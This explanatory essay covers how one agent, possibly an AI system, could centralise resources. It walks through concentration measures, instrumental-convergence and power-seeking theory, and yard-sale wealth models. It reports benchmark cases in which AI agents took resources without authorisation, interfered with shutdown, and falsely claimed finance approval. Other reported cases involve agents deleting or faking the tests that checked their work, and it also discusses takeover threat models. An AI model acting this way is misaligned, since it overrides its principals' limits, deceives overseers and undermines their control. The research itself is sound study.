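# Resource centralisation by a single agent and the societal instability it could cause

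## What it means for one agent to centralise resources

Resource centralisation is a rise in the share of a resource that one agent controls. An agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a company, a state, or an AI system that plans and acts with little supervision. A resource is a scarce input that others also need, such as computing power, energy, money, materials or land. Companies and states have centralised resources for centuries, usually on purpose. Since the 2000s, AI risk researchers have worried that an AI system could do so less deliberately, gathering resources simply because they help with a harmless task, without any wish to dominate anybody. If the system gathers enough, everyone else has less to work with, and markets, shared stocks and political arrangements that depend on resources being widely held may stop working as they did.

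### Ten agents and one supply of chips

Suppose ten agents share a fixed supply of computing power, or "compute", meaning the chips and data centres on which AI systems run. Each holds 10%. One forecasts the weather, another designs drugs, and so on. All ten are efficiency-seeking, meaning each tries to achieve as much of its goal as it can with what it has, and has no separate wish to dominate. The forecaster does not aim to own more chips than the drug designer. But more chips would allow finer forecasts, so it will take more if they are easy enough to get, and because the supply is fixed, the other nine lose every chip it takes. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, including resources, help with most final goals, so most agents would pursue them.

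The fixed supply is a simplification. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, puts the power capacity of OpenAI's computing fleet at about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. When supply grows that fast, one agent can raise its share while everyone else's holdings also grow. The other agents then lose only relative position, which matters for some purposes, such as bidding for scarce electricity, but hardly at all for others.

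Now let the ten agents trade chips at a market price. They are in equilibrium when none of them would gain by changing its own behaviour, given what the others do. Here, that means none would gain by buying or selling another chip. An equilibrium is stable if the agents tend to return to it after a disturbance. Suppose the forecaster receives extra money and buys enough chips to raise its share to 15%. If the extra chips add less to its forecasts than they would add to the work of the agents now running short, those agents will offer to buy them back at a price worth accepting. The equilibrium is then stable, because the shares return to their original levels. If instead each extra chip helps the forecaster earn the money for the next one, the shares keep moving away from where they began.

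An equilibrium can be unequal. A split in which the forecaster holds most of the chips could be a very stable equilibrium if the others can no longer afford to bid them back. An economy can also have more than one equilibrium. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy whose AI agents can practise diversion, the use of resources for a purpose their owner did not authorise. The same economy can settle at low diversion, with high profits and high human consumption, or at high diversion, with both low. (Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and at their central values only the low-diversion equilibrium existed.) Societal instability can therefore take two forms, which call for different remedies. Prices, shared stocks or institutions may keep swinging without settling, or they may settle in a worse state and stay there.

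### Measuring concentration

Economists usually summarise concentration with one of two numbers. The Gini coefficient starts from the gaps between holdings: take every pairing of agents, average the difference between their shares, and divide by twice the average share. In symbols,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / (2n²s̄),

where sᵢ is agent i's share, n the number of agents and s̄ the average share. Zero means perfect equality. The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use when they assess mergers, is the sum of the squared shares. It reaches 1 when a single agent holds everything.

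When ten agents each hold 10% of the supply, the Gini coefficient is 0 and the Herfindahl index is 0.10. If the forecaster's share rises to 55% and the other nine agents' shares fall to 5% each, both measures rise. The Gini coefficient is the average gap between agents' shares divided by twice the average share. Of the hundred ordered pairings (counting each agent paired with itself), eighteen have a gap of 50 percentage points and the rest have none, so the average gap is 9 points. Twice the average share is 20 points, which gives a Gini coefficient of 9/20 = 0.45. The Herfindahl index becomes 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325. Its reciprocal is about 3, meaning the supply is about as concentrated as if three agents held equal shares.

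| Shares among ten agents | Gini coefficient | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with 10% each | 0 | 0.10 |
| Two with 30% each, eight with 5% each | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| One with 55%, nine with 5% each | 0.45 | 0.325 |

The choice of measure matters when the concern is a single agent. In the middle row, replacing two large holders with one barely changes the Gini coefficient but raises the Herfindahl index by more than half. The Gini coefficient also ignores how many agents there are, so two agents with half each score 0, the same as ten agents with a tenth each.

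Actual ownership of AI compute is less concentrated than in the last row. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google is the largest owner, with around 25% of all compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. If the other four split the remaining 46 points evenly, the five contribute about 0.115 to the Herfindahl index. An uneven split or a few sizeable owners outside the group would raise the total, but it would still be much closer to the index for ten equal agents than to the index for one agent with 55%. The estimates do not capture every owner in the world.

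### Owning, using and denying

An agent may "control" a resource by owning it, by deciding how it is used from day to day, or by being able to stop others from using it. An agent can easily have one kind of control without another. Suppose the forecaster owns 55% of the chips, the other nine agents own 5% each, and the forecaster leases 5 percentage points to each of them. The Gini coefficient is then 0.45 for ownership but 0 for use, since all ten agents run their work on 10% of the supply. Yet the forecaster can still halve any other agent's computing power by ending its lease.

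In the AI industry, the company that uses computing hardware is often not the one that owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of AI models, own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's median estimates still place OpenAI as the largest user among five leading developers at the end of 2025, with computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 1.6 million for Google DeepMind. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the order could be the reverse. Google owns far more hardware than its AI laboratory uses, and Epoch AI notes that its chips also serve its other products and its outside cloud customers.

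The power to deny is harder to observe, because it shows only when somebody exercises it or threatens to. In May 2026 SpaceX leased Colossus 1, a data centre with roughly 220,000 Nvidia processors, to Anthropic, a competitor of its own AI business. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, claimed a right to take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI acted in ways that damage humanity. The press release did not mention such a right, and it was unclear whether the contract did. According to the SpaceX prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could leave on 90 days' notice, which gave SpaceX a simpler way to withdraw the computing power. The companies later amended the terms so that neither could give notice before January 2027, according to *Anthropic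 and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a commentary on their filings.

The power to deny access to chips is a matter of degree. Notice periods delay its use, lost rent makes it expensive, and substitutes weaken its effect. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans, for example. A landlord has less power than its share of the chips suggests if its tenant can move within a month, and more if no other data centre has room.

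### Who the single agent could be

The simplest candidate for a single agent is one AI system that pursues one goal. Many copies of a system could also act as one agent if they share a goal. A common controller, meaning a single decision-maker that directs the AI agents of many firms, could also count as one agent, even though each firm keeps its own name and owners. Pinter includes such a controller in an extension of the model and finds that putting more firms under it can increase or reduce diversion. A company or a state is also a candidate. The law already treats a company as one actor even though its shareholders, managers and staff change.

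AI systems have no such settled boundary. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection and brings in models from other companies to help. Months later the police arrive because something in the group entered a defence contractor's network. The culprit could be one agent, one of seventeen, or some larger team. They propose counting agents by their goals, and illustrate this with identical twins. If each twin cares only about herself, the law has to punish the one who committed the offence. If both are content whenever either gets what she wants, punishing one achieves nothing, and the law should treat the pair as a single agent.

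Applying that rule is difficult. Arbel and colleagues list six obstacles:

- Swarms of copies show no clear line between one bundle of beliefs and goals and the next.
- Models from different developers can work as a team.
- An agent's parts can change one at a time until nothing of the original remains.
- Some instances last minutes and others years.
- A copy may carry over only the model's trained parameters, or its instructions and whole conversation as well.
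- Observers have to infer goals from behaviour, which can mislead them.

In shutdown tests by Palisade Research, models that already resisted being switched off resisted more when the prompt stated that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues cite this as a sign that some models extend concern to their copies, but the evidence is modest because the behaviour shifted with small changes of wording.

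Miscounting agents distorts the measures of concentration. If six of the ten agents with 10% each in the earlier example turn out to be copies with one shared goal, the correct count is five agents, one with 60% and four with 10%. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.40 and the Herfindahl index from 0.10 to 0.40, even though no chips have been transferred. A regulator could easily miss this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a company must register a new subsidiary, whereas an AI agent can create lasting copies of itself with no registration and no record of the legal authority under which each one acts.

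### From "basic drives" to power concentration

The modern argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example in the accompanying conference talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot built to play chess. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more space, time, energy and matter, and the goal of winning at chess gives no weight to the people who lose those things. The qualification "unless explicitly counteracted" means that Omohundro was describing a default that designers have to work against, and it leaves open how hard that work is.

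The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case of centralisation a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, a powerful machine that kept to a few background rules, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A singleton may contain many independent agents, so one agent need not own everything.

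Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". Whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the circumstances, and one that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. The advantage also differs from a large share of resources. An agent could hold 55% of the chips and be unable to dominate anyone, and a much smaller holder could come out ahead if its resource suddenly became the one that mattered most. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the second point in the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. He wrote that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90% after a drastic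 revaluation. But he thought such an abrupt and unexpected change not too likely, and if change was not rapid, he saw little reason to treat AI as a special case.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define the danger by its effect on people and set the threshold below world domination. They apply the term only when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that power is used to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even against resistance. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a less demanding definition, the ability to influence how probable various outcomes are, and treats money, energy and compute as all-purpose resources that increase it. An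 agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without anyone else losing any, for instance by building a new power station for its own use. Its gain becomes the kind of power that worries Stead and Hobbs only when the resource is scarce or the agent uses its holdings against others.

### Four steps, each of which can fail

Three conditions must hold before the forecaster with its 10% becomes a danger to the other nine. First, it needs a motive to accumulate more than its present task requires, which a task with a clear end point might not provide. Second, its lead has to compound, so that reaching 15% makes 20% easier to reach. That could fail to happen if rivals can easily copy its methods, or if each additional chip improves the forecasts less than the last. Third, the concentration has to disturb an equilibrium on which others depend, whether in prices and wages, in a shared stock such as water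 or electricity, or in the balance of political power.

Finally, attempts to correct the concentration have to fail. Customers may leave, competitors may catch up, owners may switch off an AI system, and governments may cap, break up or tax the agent's holdings. How well any of these works depends on who the agent is. A competition authority can order a company to sell its data centres, but it has no such power over a foreign state, and switching off one AI system does little if sixteen copies with the same goal are still running.

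## Why an efficient agent might gather more than its task needs

Whether the forecaster stops at its 10% of the chips depends largely on how its owner worded its goal. A fixed goal, such as "meet this standard as cheaply as you can", gives an efficient agent a reason to stop buying chips, while an open-ended goal, such as "make the best forecast you can", usually does not, even though the two instructions sound similar.

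### Enough chips, or more chips

Suppose the quality of a forecast is 10√x, where x is the number of units of computing power used to make it. Each extra unit then improves the forecast less than the one before. If the owner asks for a quality of 40 at the lowest cost, the agent needs 16 units, because 10√16 = 40. A seventeenth unit would cost money and add nothing the owner asked for, so the agent wouldn't buy one, and would sell one it was given.

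Suppose the owner instead asks for the best forecast that $100 can buy, at $1 a unit. The agent buys 100 units. The seventeenth raises quality by 1.2 points and the hundredth by only 0.5, but the agent still buys the hundredth because it improves the forecast and the agent has no other use for the money under this goal. With $1,000, it would buy 1,000 units for the same reason.

A company usually weighs extra output against its cost. If each point of quality earns $4, the profit from x units is 40√x − x dollars, which peaks at 400 units. The company stops gathering there, with 25 times as many units as the agent with the fixed target.

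Efficiency itself then pulls these agents in different directions. Suppose a better method doubles the quality that any given amount of computing power produces:

| Goal | Units bought | Units bought with the better method |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of 40 at the lowest cost | 16 | 4 |
| Highest quality for $100 | 100 | 100 |
| Highest profit | 400 | 1,600 |

The agent with a fixed target needs less, while the company buys four times as much because every unit now earns more. The fourfold increase depends on the square root and on the assumption that customers keep paying $4 a point, but in many markets a company would still buy more.

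Even a task with a clear end point can become open-ended if the agent maximises its chance of success. Suppose the forecaster has to deliver one forecast by noon, and each machine it uses fails one time in ten, independently of the others. One machine gives it a 90% chance of delivering, two give 99% and three give 99.9%. No number gives 100%, so an agent that pays nothing for machines always has some reason to add another. If delivery is worth $1,000 and each machine costs $1, the third machine adds $9 of expected value and the fourth adds 90 cents, so the agent stops at three. Even if delivery is worth $1 million, it stops at six. The worrying case is therefore an agent whose goal leaves out the cost of the resources it takes and the harm to other people from taking them. Designers can also put a ceiling on the goal, but this is harder than it sounds.

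### From almost any goal to the same means

These examples depend on knowing the agent's goal, whereas the instrumental convergence argument is meant to predict behaviour without that knowledge. Bostrom, quoted in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), argues that some means would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He also holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, an observer cannot assume that an intelligent system has modest or kind aims, and has to ask what most of the possible aims have in common.

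The argument also assumes that agents do what promotes their goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that this requires an account of what it is to promote a goal. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. The examples above and most of the formal work use this account.

### A theorem about keeping options open

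*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the claim for a simple kind of world called a Markov decision process. This world has a finite number of states, and each action moves the agent from one state to another, sometimes at random. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent chooses its actions to collect as much reward as possible over time. It may discount later rewards, multiplying their value by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.

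They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across the goals it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes reward the agent did not bring about, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents.

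If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state for ever has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With n states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1), so each extra option increases its power, but the tenth adds less than 0.01.

Suppose a left door and a right door lead to separate regions that the agent can reach in no other way, and the right-hand region contains a copy of the left-hand one under different labels. The theorem implies that going right is optimal for at least as many goals as going left. The count covers every way of shuffling a reward function's values among the states, and the result holds for any starting reward function.

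A small example shows why. An agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to state A, and the right door leads to states B and C, where the agent can stay in whichever it prefers. The three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, so there are six possible arrangements. A patient agent goes to the state with reward 3, which is behind the right door in four of the six. If the right door led to 99 states instead of two, the agent would go right in 99% of the arrangements.

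The original result guaranteed this tendency for only "at least half" of shuffled reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the tendency grows with the number of copies. In one small example, where an agent can either enter or avoid a shutdown state, they raised the guaranteed share of shuffled reward functions that favour avoiding it from a half to three-quarters.

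The proof assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and finds the best route. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that the real world is not fully observable and that trained systems need not come close to the best route. They therefore also studied a range of decision-makers, from ones that choose optimally to ones that choose at random.

A more important gap for centralisation is that the theorem covers only keeping options open and, where shutdown is a dead end on the map, avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues add the conjecture that optimal agents would go on to seek power by "accumulating resources to the detriment of any other agents". The conjecture looks reasonable when resources are free, since a forecaster with 15% of the chips can do everything it could do with 10%, by leaving the rest idle, and more. But if it has to spend money or time to get the chips, buying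 them closes off some options while opening others, and the options available after buying may no longer include a copy of those available without buying.

### Which position is the more powerful one?

Tarsney assumes less about the world. An agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events and picks the branch with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the agent's utilities at random under three conditions: the draw favours no outcome over any other, it rules out no pattern of preferences, and it almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything.

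Each branch gives the agent a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it could bring about. A branch that gives the agent more power offers a wider set, and Tarsney tests four definitions of "wider".

| What the more powerful branch offers | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| Everything the other branch offers, and more | Picks it more than half the time |
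| Everything the other branch offers, with room to improve in every direction | Picks it almost certainly |
| A relabelled copy of what the other branch offers, and more | Picks it at least half the time |
| A relabelled copy of what the other branch offers, with room to improve in every direction | Picks it more than half the time |

All-purpose resources would fall in the "almost certainly" row, because more money or computing power could improve an agent's odds whatever it wants. Tarsney concedes that this takes quite a bit of idealisation. If it holds, the agent will also accept some risk to get these resources. For example, if the forecaster expects a utility of 0.60 with its present chips and 0.66 with more, and a failed attempt to get more would leave it with 0, it should try as long as the chance of failure is below about 9%.

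However, most real choices give up one kind of control to gain another. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover every pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do. The proof uses a choice between protection and promotion. For example, with ten possible outcomes, an agent that chooses protection rules out one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. If it chooses promotion, it raises one outcome to a 25% chance, and the other nine get about 8% each.

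An agent that is happy with nine of the outcomes and wants to avoid the tenth prefers protection, which gives it a utility of 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers promotion, which gives it 0.25 instead of 0.11. Which option is more powerful depends on what the agent wants. A forecaster faces a similar choice between backup generators, which protect it against a disaster, and extra chips, which improve its best forecasts.

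The problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent in this framework could do better than absolute power, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. So the theory predicts most about an agent with a real chance of controlling almost everything, and least in a world with many strong actors, where seeking power is risky and requires giving up other things the agent values. An observer would therefore get the least guidance while the forecaster still holds 10% of the chips, which is also when the forecaster would be easiest to stop.

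### Useful to have, rational to pursue

Two philosophers have disputed the inference that an agent will gather resources because they would be useful. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that being a billionaire would help with many of Gallow's own projects, but that trying to become one would not be worth the time or the risk of failure. For some goals, gathering resources is plainly irrational. If an AI system wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources on the way would delay it.

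Gallow's deeper objection is that the route an agent takes can be part of the outcome. In Turner and colleagues' model, different routes can end in the same state, and the agent does not mind which one it took. Tarsney's "everything the other branch offers, and more" needs a similar overlap. But suppose an agent wants to calculate the digits of π and dislikes interrupting the work to collect more chips, as it might. Then "calculate" and "collect chips, then calculate" lead to different outcomes, and neither option offers everything the other does. Gallow shows that in a one-off choice between two such acts, randomly drawn desires are equally likely to favour either.

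With three or more acts, some tilt reappears, but towards acts with predictable results. If the draws follow a bell curve, the spread in how much a random agent might value an act is proportional to √(Σp²), where the p's are the probabilities of the act's possible results. A certain result gives 1, and ten equally likely results give 0.32. Acts with a wider spread are more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the probabilities of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%, which is only a weak drive.

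Over a series of decisions, Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving one's present desires and a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later, but none towards resources as such. In some cases, the acts that leave more choices may also be ones that gather resources. An online commenter argued that most random goals would favour gaining control early and using it later. Gallow's reply expressed no confidence about what random desires would favour in that decision. This leaves unsettled the case that matters most for accumulation, in which an agent invests now and spends later.

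Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that resources would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue them, and that many agents will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Many people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world. People hold back partly because they fear failure, but also because they care about fairness and about one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state seeking power need not obliterate every competitor, because it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

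Thorstad objects to the theorem itself with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the rest of the map has 100, shuffling the rewards puts the highest one in Dreamland about 91% of the time. A defender of the theorem could accept that most agents would go there, but then providing a Dreamland would be an easy remedy for the danger. The defender could instead reply that a sensible agent would value all those sheep alike. That seems right, but it means giving up the assumption that counting states helps much in predicting what an agent will do.

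The same worry applies to shuffling in general. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and this is a result of his upbringing, not a lucky accident, even though many possible people have the opposite values. Training likewise shapes an AI system's goals, so the share of possible goals that favour accumulation may be a poor guide to the goals developers produce. Tarsney largely agrees, and offers no argument that the goals of real systems will resemble random ones.

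Thorstad adds that language models already understand moral limits. When asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible reasons. That is weak evidence, because a model can describe a limit correctly and still cross it while working on a task.

These objections weaken the prediction of a takeover by default more than the prediction of centralisation, which requires much less. An agent that mildly prefers more chips and can get them cheaply could raise its share every year without wanting to disempower anybody, and neither Gallow nor Thorstad shows that such agents will be rare. Arguments about random goals are irrelevant to companies and states, because observers already know a good deal about what they want. A company that maximises profit buys its 400 units for ordinary reasons. The dispute is mainly about AI systems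 whose goals nobody can determine, and settling it for them will take experiments because the theorems don't.

### What AI agents took in tests

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models as agents on seven ordinary office and computing jobs. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as spending another team's money or interfering with a scheduled shutdown. Each model did eight versions of each job three times, for 1,680 runs in all. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

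Two of the jobs involve acquiring resources. In the budget job, a team was about to run out of cloud-computing credits, and the agent could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. According to the project page for *Instrumental Choices*, agents did this in 37 runs (15.4%), and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for 17 of them. In the quota job, the agent could get a training job onto scarce processors by submitting it from a higher-priority account that was not its own. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did this, in 4 runs (1.7%). A general tendency to acquire resources would not obviously produce such a gap, so the details of each job must matter a lot.

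Comparing the versions shows what moved the agents:

- When the official procedure could not succeed, shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points.
- When the rules allowed the shortcut but it did not help with the job, agents took it 7.6 points less often than when the rules allowed it and it did help.
- Telling the agent that the job was critical made no difference.

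The effect of usefulness is what one would expect from the instrumental convergence argument. The null result for critical jobs fits the argument less well, since an agent that weighed success against the rules should break the rules more often when more depends on success.

The motive for taking credits could be narrow. In two runs, the team was still 500 credits short after the agent had made every permitted saving, and an official extension would have come too late. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, moved exactly 500 credits from another team without authorisation, which was no more than the task needed, and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the accounts later. In a different run, Gemini 3 Flash came closer to taking more than it needed. It reported holding 580 credits against a projected shortfall of 80 and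 falsely described the transfer as approved by finance.

The transcripts are also relevant to Thorstad's point about understanding. In a model-assisted review of the 86 cases, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear evidence in 83 that the agent took a shortcut for the sake of the task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had first tried the official procedure, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a document that marked the boundary before crossing it. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, a reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking policy reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18.

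Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, looked for excess more directly. They put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and counted any attempt to gain resources, escape supervision or avoid being switched off that went further than the job required. An AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40. Corrected for the judge's errors, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rate was partly due to confusion, because it tended to start later jobs in the queue before anyone had assigned them to it. Attempts to acquire resources were rare, averaging 0.87% before the correction.

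The behaviour was more common in difficult work. The rate was 8.7% for tasks that took a model 16 to 20 turns, against 1.0% for those that took five or fewer. Together with the blocked procedures in *Instrumental Choices*, this suggests that present-day agents overreach mostly when they are stuck. If they were driven to accumulate, they should also overreach when the work is going well.

Low rates could also mean that a test cannot detect the behaviour. To check this, Azarm and colleagues instructed one model to seek extra privileges and persist when told to stop, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs. A test can also overcount. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming AI with the 1970s experiments that seemed to show apes learning language, which relied on striking anecdotes and had few control conditions. *Instrumental Choices*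 included the kind of control they ask for, the version of each job in which the shortcut was useless, and this makes its result more convincing than a collection of alarming transcripts would be.

Neither benchmark covered the models released in the autumn of 2026, and results for one model are a poor guide to another, even from the same developer. In the tests by Azarm and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a corrected rate of 0.78%, about a seventh of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Agents may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but searching the transcripts cannot detect suspicion that the agents did not express.

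Some agents tampered with the tests meant to check their work. Azarm and colleagues counted this separately from power-seeking. GPT-5.2 spent 15 turns failing to set up a server and then deleted the script that tested it. GPT-5 Mini could not build a working copy of a database program, so it made a fake one that returned the answers needed to pass the test. The agents took control of the tests for a narrow purpose, and nothing in these cases suggests that they were trying to keep resources for later use.

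### Short tests and long-run accumulation

Each run in *Instrumental Choices* ends after a single job. *SysAdmin* chains ten tasks of up to 25 turns each, and Azarm and colleagues say this may be too short for instrumental convergence to emerge. They suggest tests that last days or weeks, in which an agent could build up control over its environment.

Multiplying the short-run rates does not give an estimate of how much an agent would accumulate over time. If an agent acquired something it should not have in 0.87% of tasks, and tasks were independent, it would have about a 58% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tasks. But a single acquisition could matter a great deal if the agent keeps it and builds on it, while a hundred small ones add up to nothing if the agent forgets them or its owner reverses them. The benchmarks record whether an agent took something, but they do not include a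 market in which it could invest what it took and earn more.

Both benchmarks also test only for conduct that breaks a rule or goes beyond an assigned task. If an owner tells an agent to maximise profit and approves every purchase, the agent could go from 16 units of computing power to 1,600 without triggering a warning in either.

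## How a small lead can grow into a dominant share

A company's share of total computing power rises only while its computing power grows faster than everyone else's. If it goes from 16 units to 1,600 while everyone else's also grows a hundredfold, its share stays the same. To become dominant, it has to grow much faster than the others or keep growing faster for a long time. Luck can make a company dominant even in a fair market. A growth rate that stays above everyone else's can do it faster, and growth that speeds up with size can do it faster still. The same arithmetic applies to AI systems and states, but what might interrupt the process differs a good deal between them and companies.

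### Luck in a fair market

The yard-sale model is a toy economy that Anirban Chakraborti introduced in 2002. Pairs of agents meet at random and trade. Neither agent knows exactly what the goods are worth, so each trade leaves one a little better off at the other's expense. The amount at stake is a fraction b of the poorer agent's wealth, and a fair coin toss determines who gains it. Nobody produces anything, so total wealth stays the same.

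The Pudding (2022), a website of visual essays, works through the case where b is 0.2. You start with $1,000, lose the first bet and have $800. You can then stake only $160, so winning the second bet brings you to $960. You have lost 4% of your money despite winning half your bets. The order of the win and the loss doesn't matter, because 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96 either way.

While an agent is the poorer of the two, the logarithm of its wealth changes on average by

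½ ln(1 + b) + ½ ln(1 − b) = ½ ln(1 − b²)

in each trade. This is negative for any b between 0 and 1. When b is 0.2 it comes to about −0.02, so the agent's typical wealth falls by 2% a trade. If it wins 50 trades out of 100 it keeps only 13% of what it had. To come out ahead it must win at least 56, and the chance of that is about 14%.

Each bet is still fair, however. After two bets, an agent that started with $1,000 is equally likely to have $1,440, $960, $960 or $640. These results average exactly $1,000, but three of the four are below it. As the bets continue, the average depends on fewer and fewer lucky agents, while the typical agent gets poorer. The poorer agent may lose its money over time even if the odds favour it. In Scientific American's *Is Inequality Inevitable?*, the mathematician Bruce Boghosian describes a casino game in which heads adds 20% to your money and tails removes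 17%. A single $100 bet gains $1.50 on average, but five heads and five tails turn $100 into $98.02.

The stake is only a small part of the richer agent's fortune. That agent can therefore survive a long run of losses, as Wagner (2025) points out in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution*. The poorer agent's stakes shrink along with its wealth, so its losses become harder and harder to win back.

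With more than two agents, one of them still ends up with everything, which is called wealth condensation. *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (Börgers and Greengard, 2023) gives a short proof using the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared shares. A trade with a stake of ω, as a share of total wealth, raises the index by 2ω² on average. If ten agents hold 10% each and b is 0.2, the first stake is 2% of total wealth, and the index rises from 0.1000 to 0.1008 whoever wins.

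The index can never exceed 1, so the expected increases from all future trades must add up to less than 1. This is possible only if the stakes shrink toward zero. Each stake is a fixed fraction of the poorer partner's wealth, and any two agents may trade. The poorer agent in every possible pair must therefore end up with almost nothing, so only one agent can have more than that.

Börgers and Greengard show that an agent's chance of ending up with everything equals its starting share, so the early leader may not win. A forecaster with 15% of the wealth has a 15% chance of getting the rest and an 85% chance of losing what it has. Staking a smaller fraction of its wealth doesn't change an agent's chance of winning in the end.

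An early lead helps even more if wealth also improves the odds of winning a trade, for example through cheaper loans or better advice. If the richer agent wins 55% of the time and b is still 0.2, the poorer agent's typical wealth falls by about 4% a trade instead of 2%. Condensation still follows, but Börgers and Greengard have no formula for who wins in this case.

The result depends heavily on how the stake is set. Wagner compares the yard-sale rule with one under which the loser pays a fraction of its own wealth. If two agents hold 60 and 40 and the fraction is a fifth, the richer one either loses 12 or gains 8, so it loses 2 on average and the pair drifts back towards equality. Wagner doubts that any profit-seeking agent would accept such terms from a poorer partner, which is a reason to prefer the yard-sale rule, but also says that models of this kind lack robust empirical support. Boghosian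 concedes that the basic yard-sale model doesn't fit real wealth distributions, and even a small wealth tax shared out equally would prevent one agent from getting everything.

The outcome also depends on who can trade with whom. In a follow-up, *Local wealth condensation for yard-sale models with wealth-dependent biases* (2024), Börgers and Greengard let only some pairs of agents trade. Wealth then condenses locally, so several agents stay rich and all their trading partners become poor. Three simulations on the same network ended with two, three and four rich agents. Vazquez Von Bibow and Perotti (2025), in *Study of the Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution*, found the same pattern on random networks. Two rich agents who trade with each other keep betting until one is ruined, so agents can stay rich only if they don't trade with other rich agents. If ten agents stood in a ring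 and traded only with their neighbours, up to five could stay rich.

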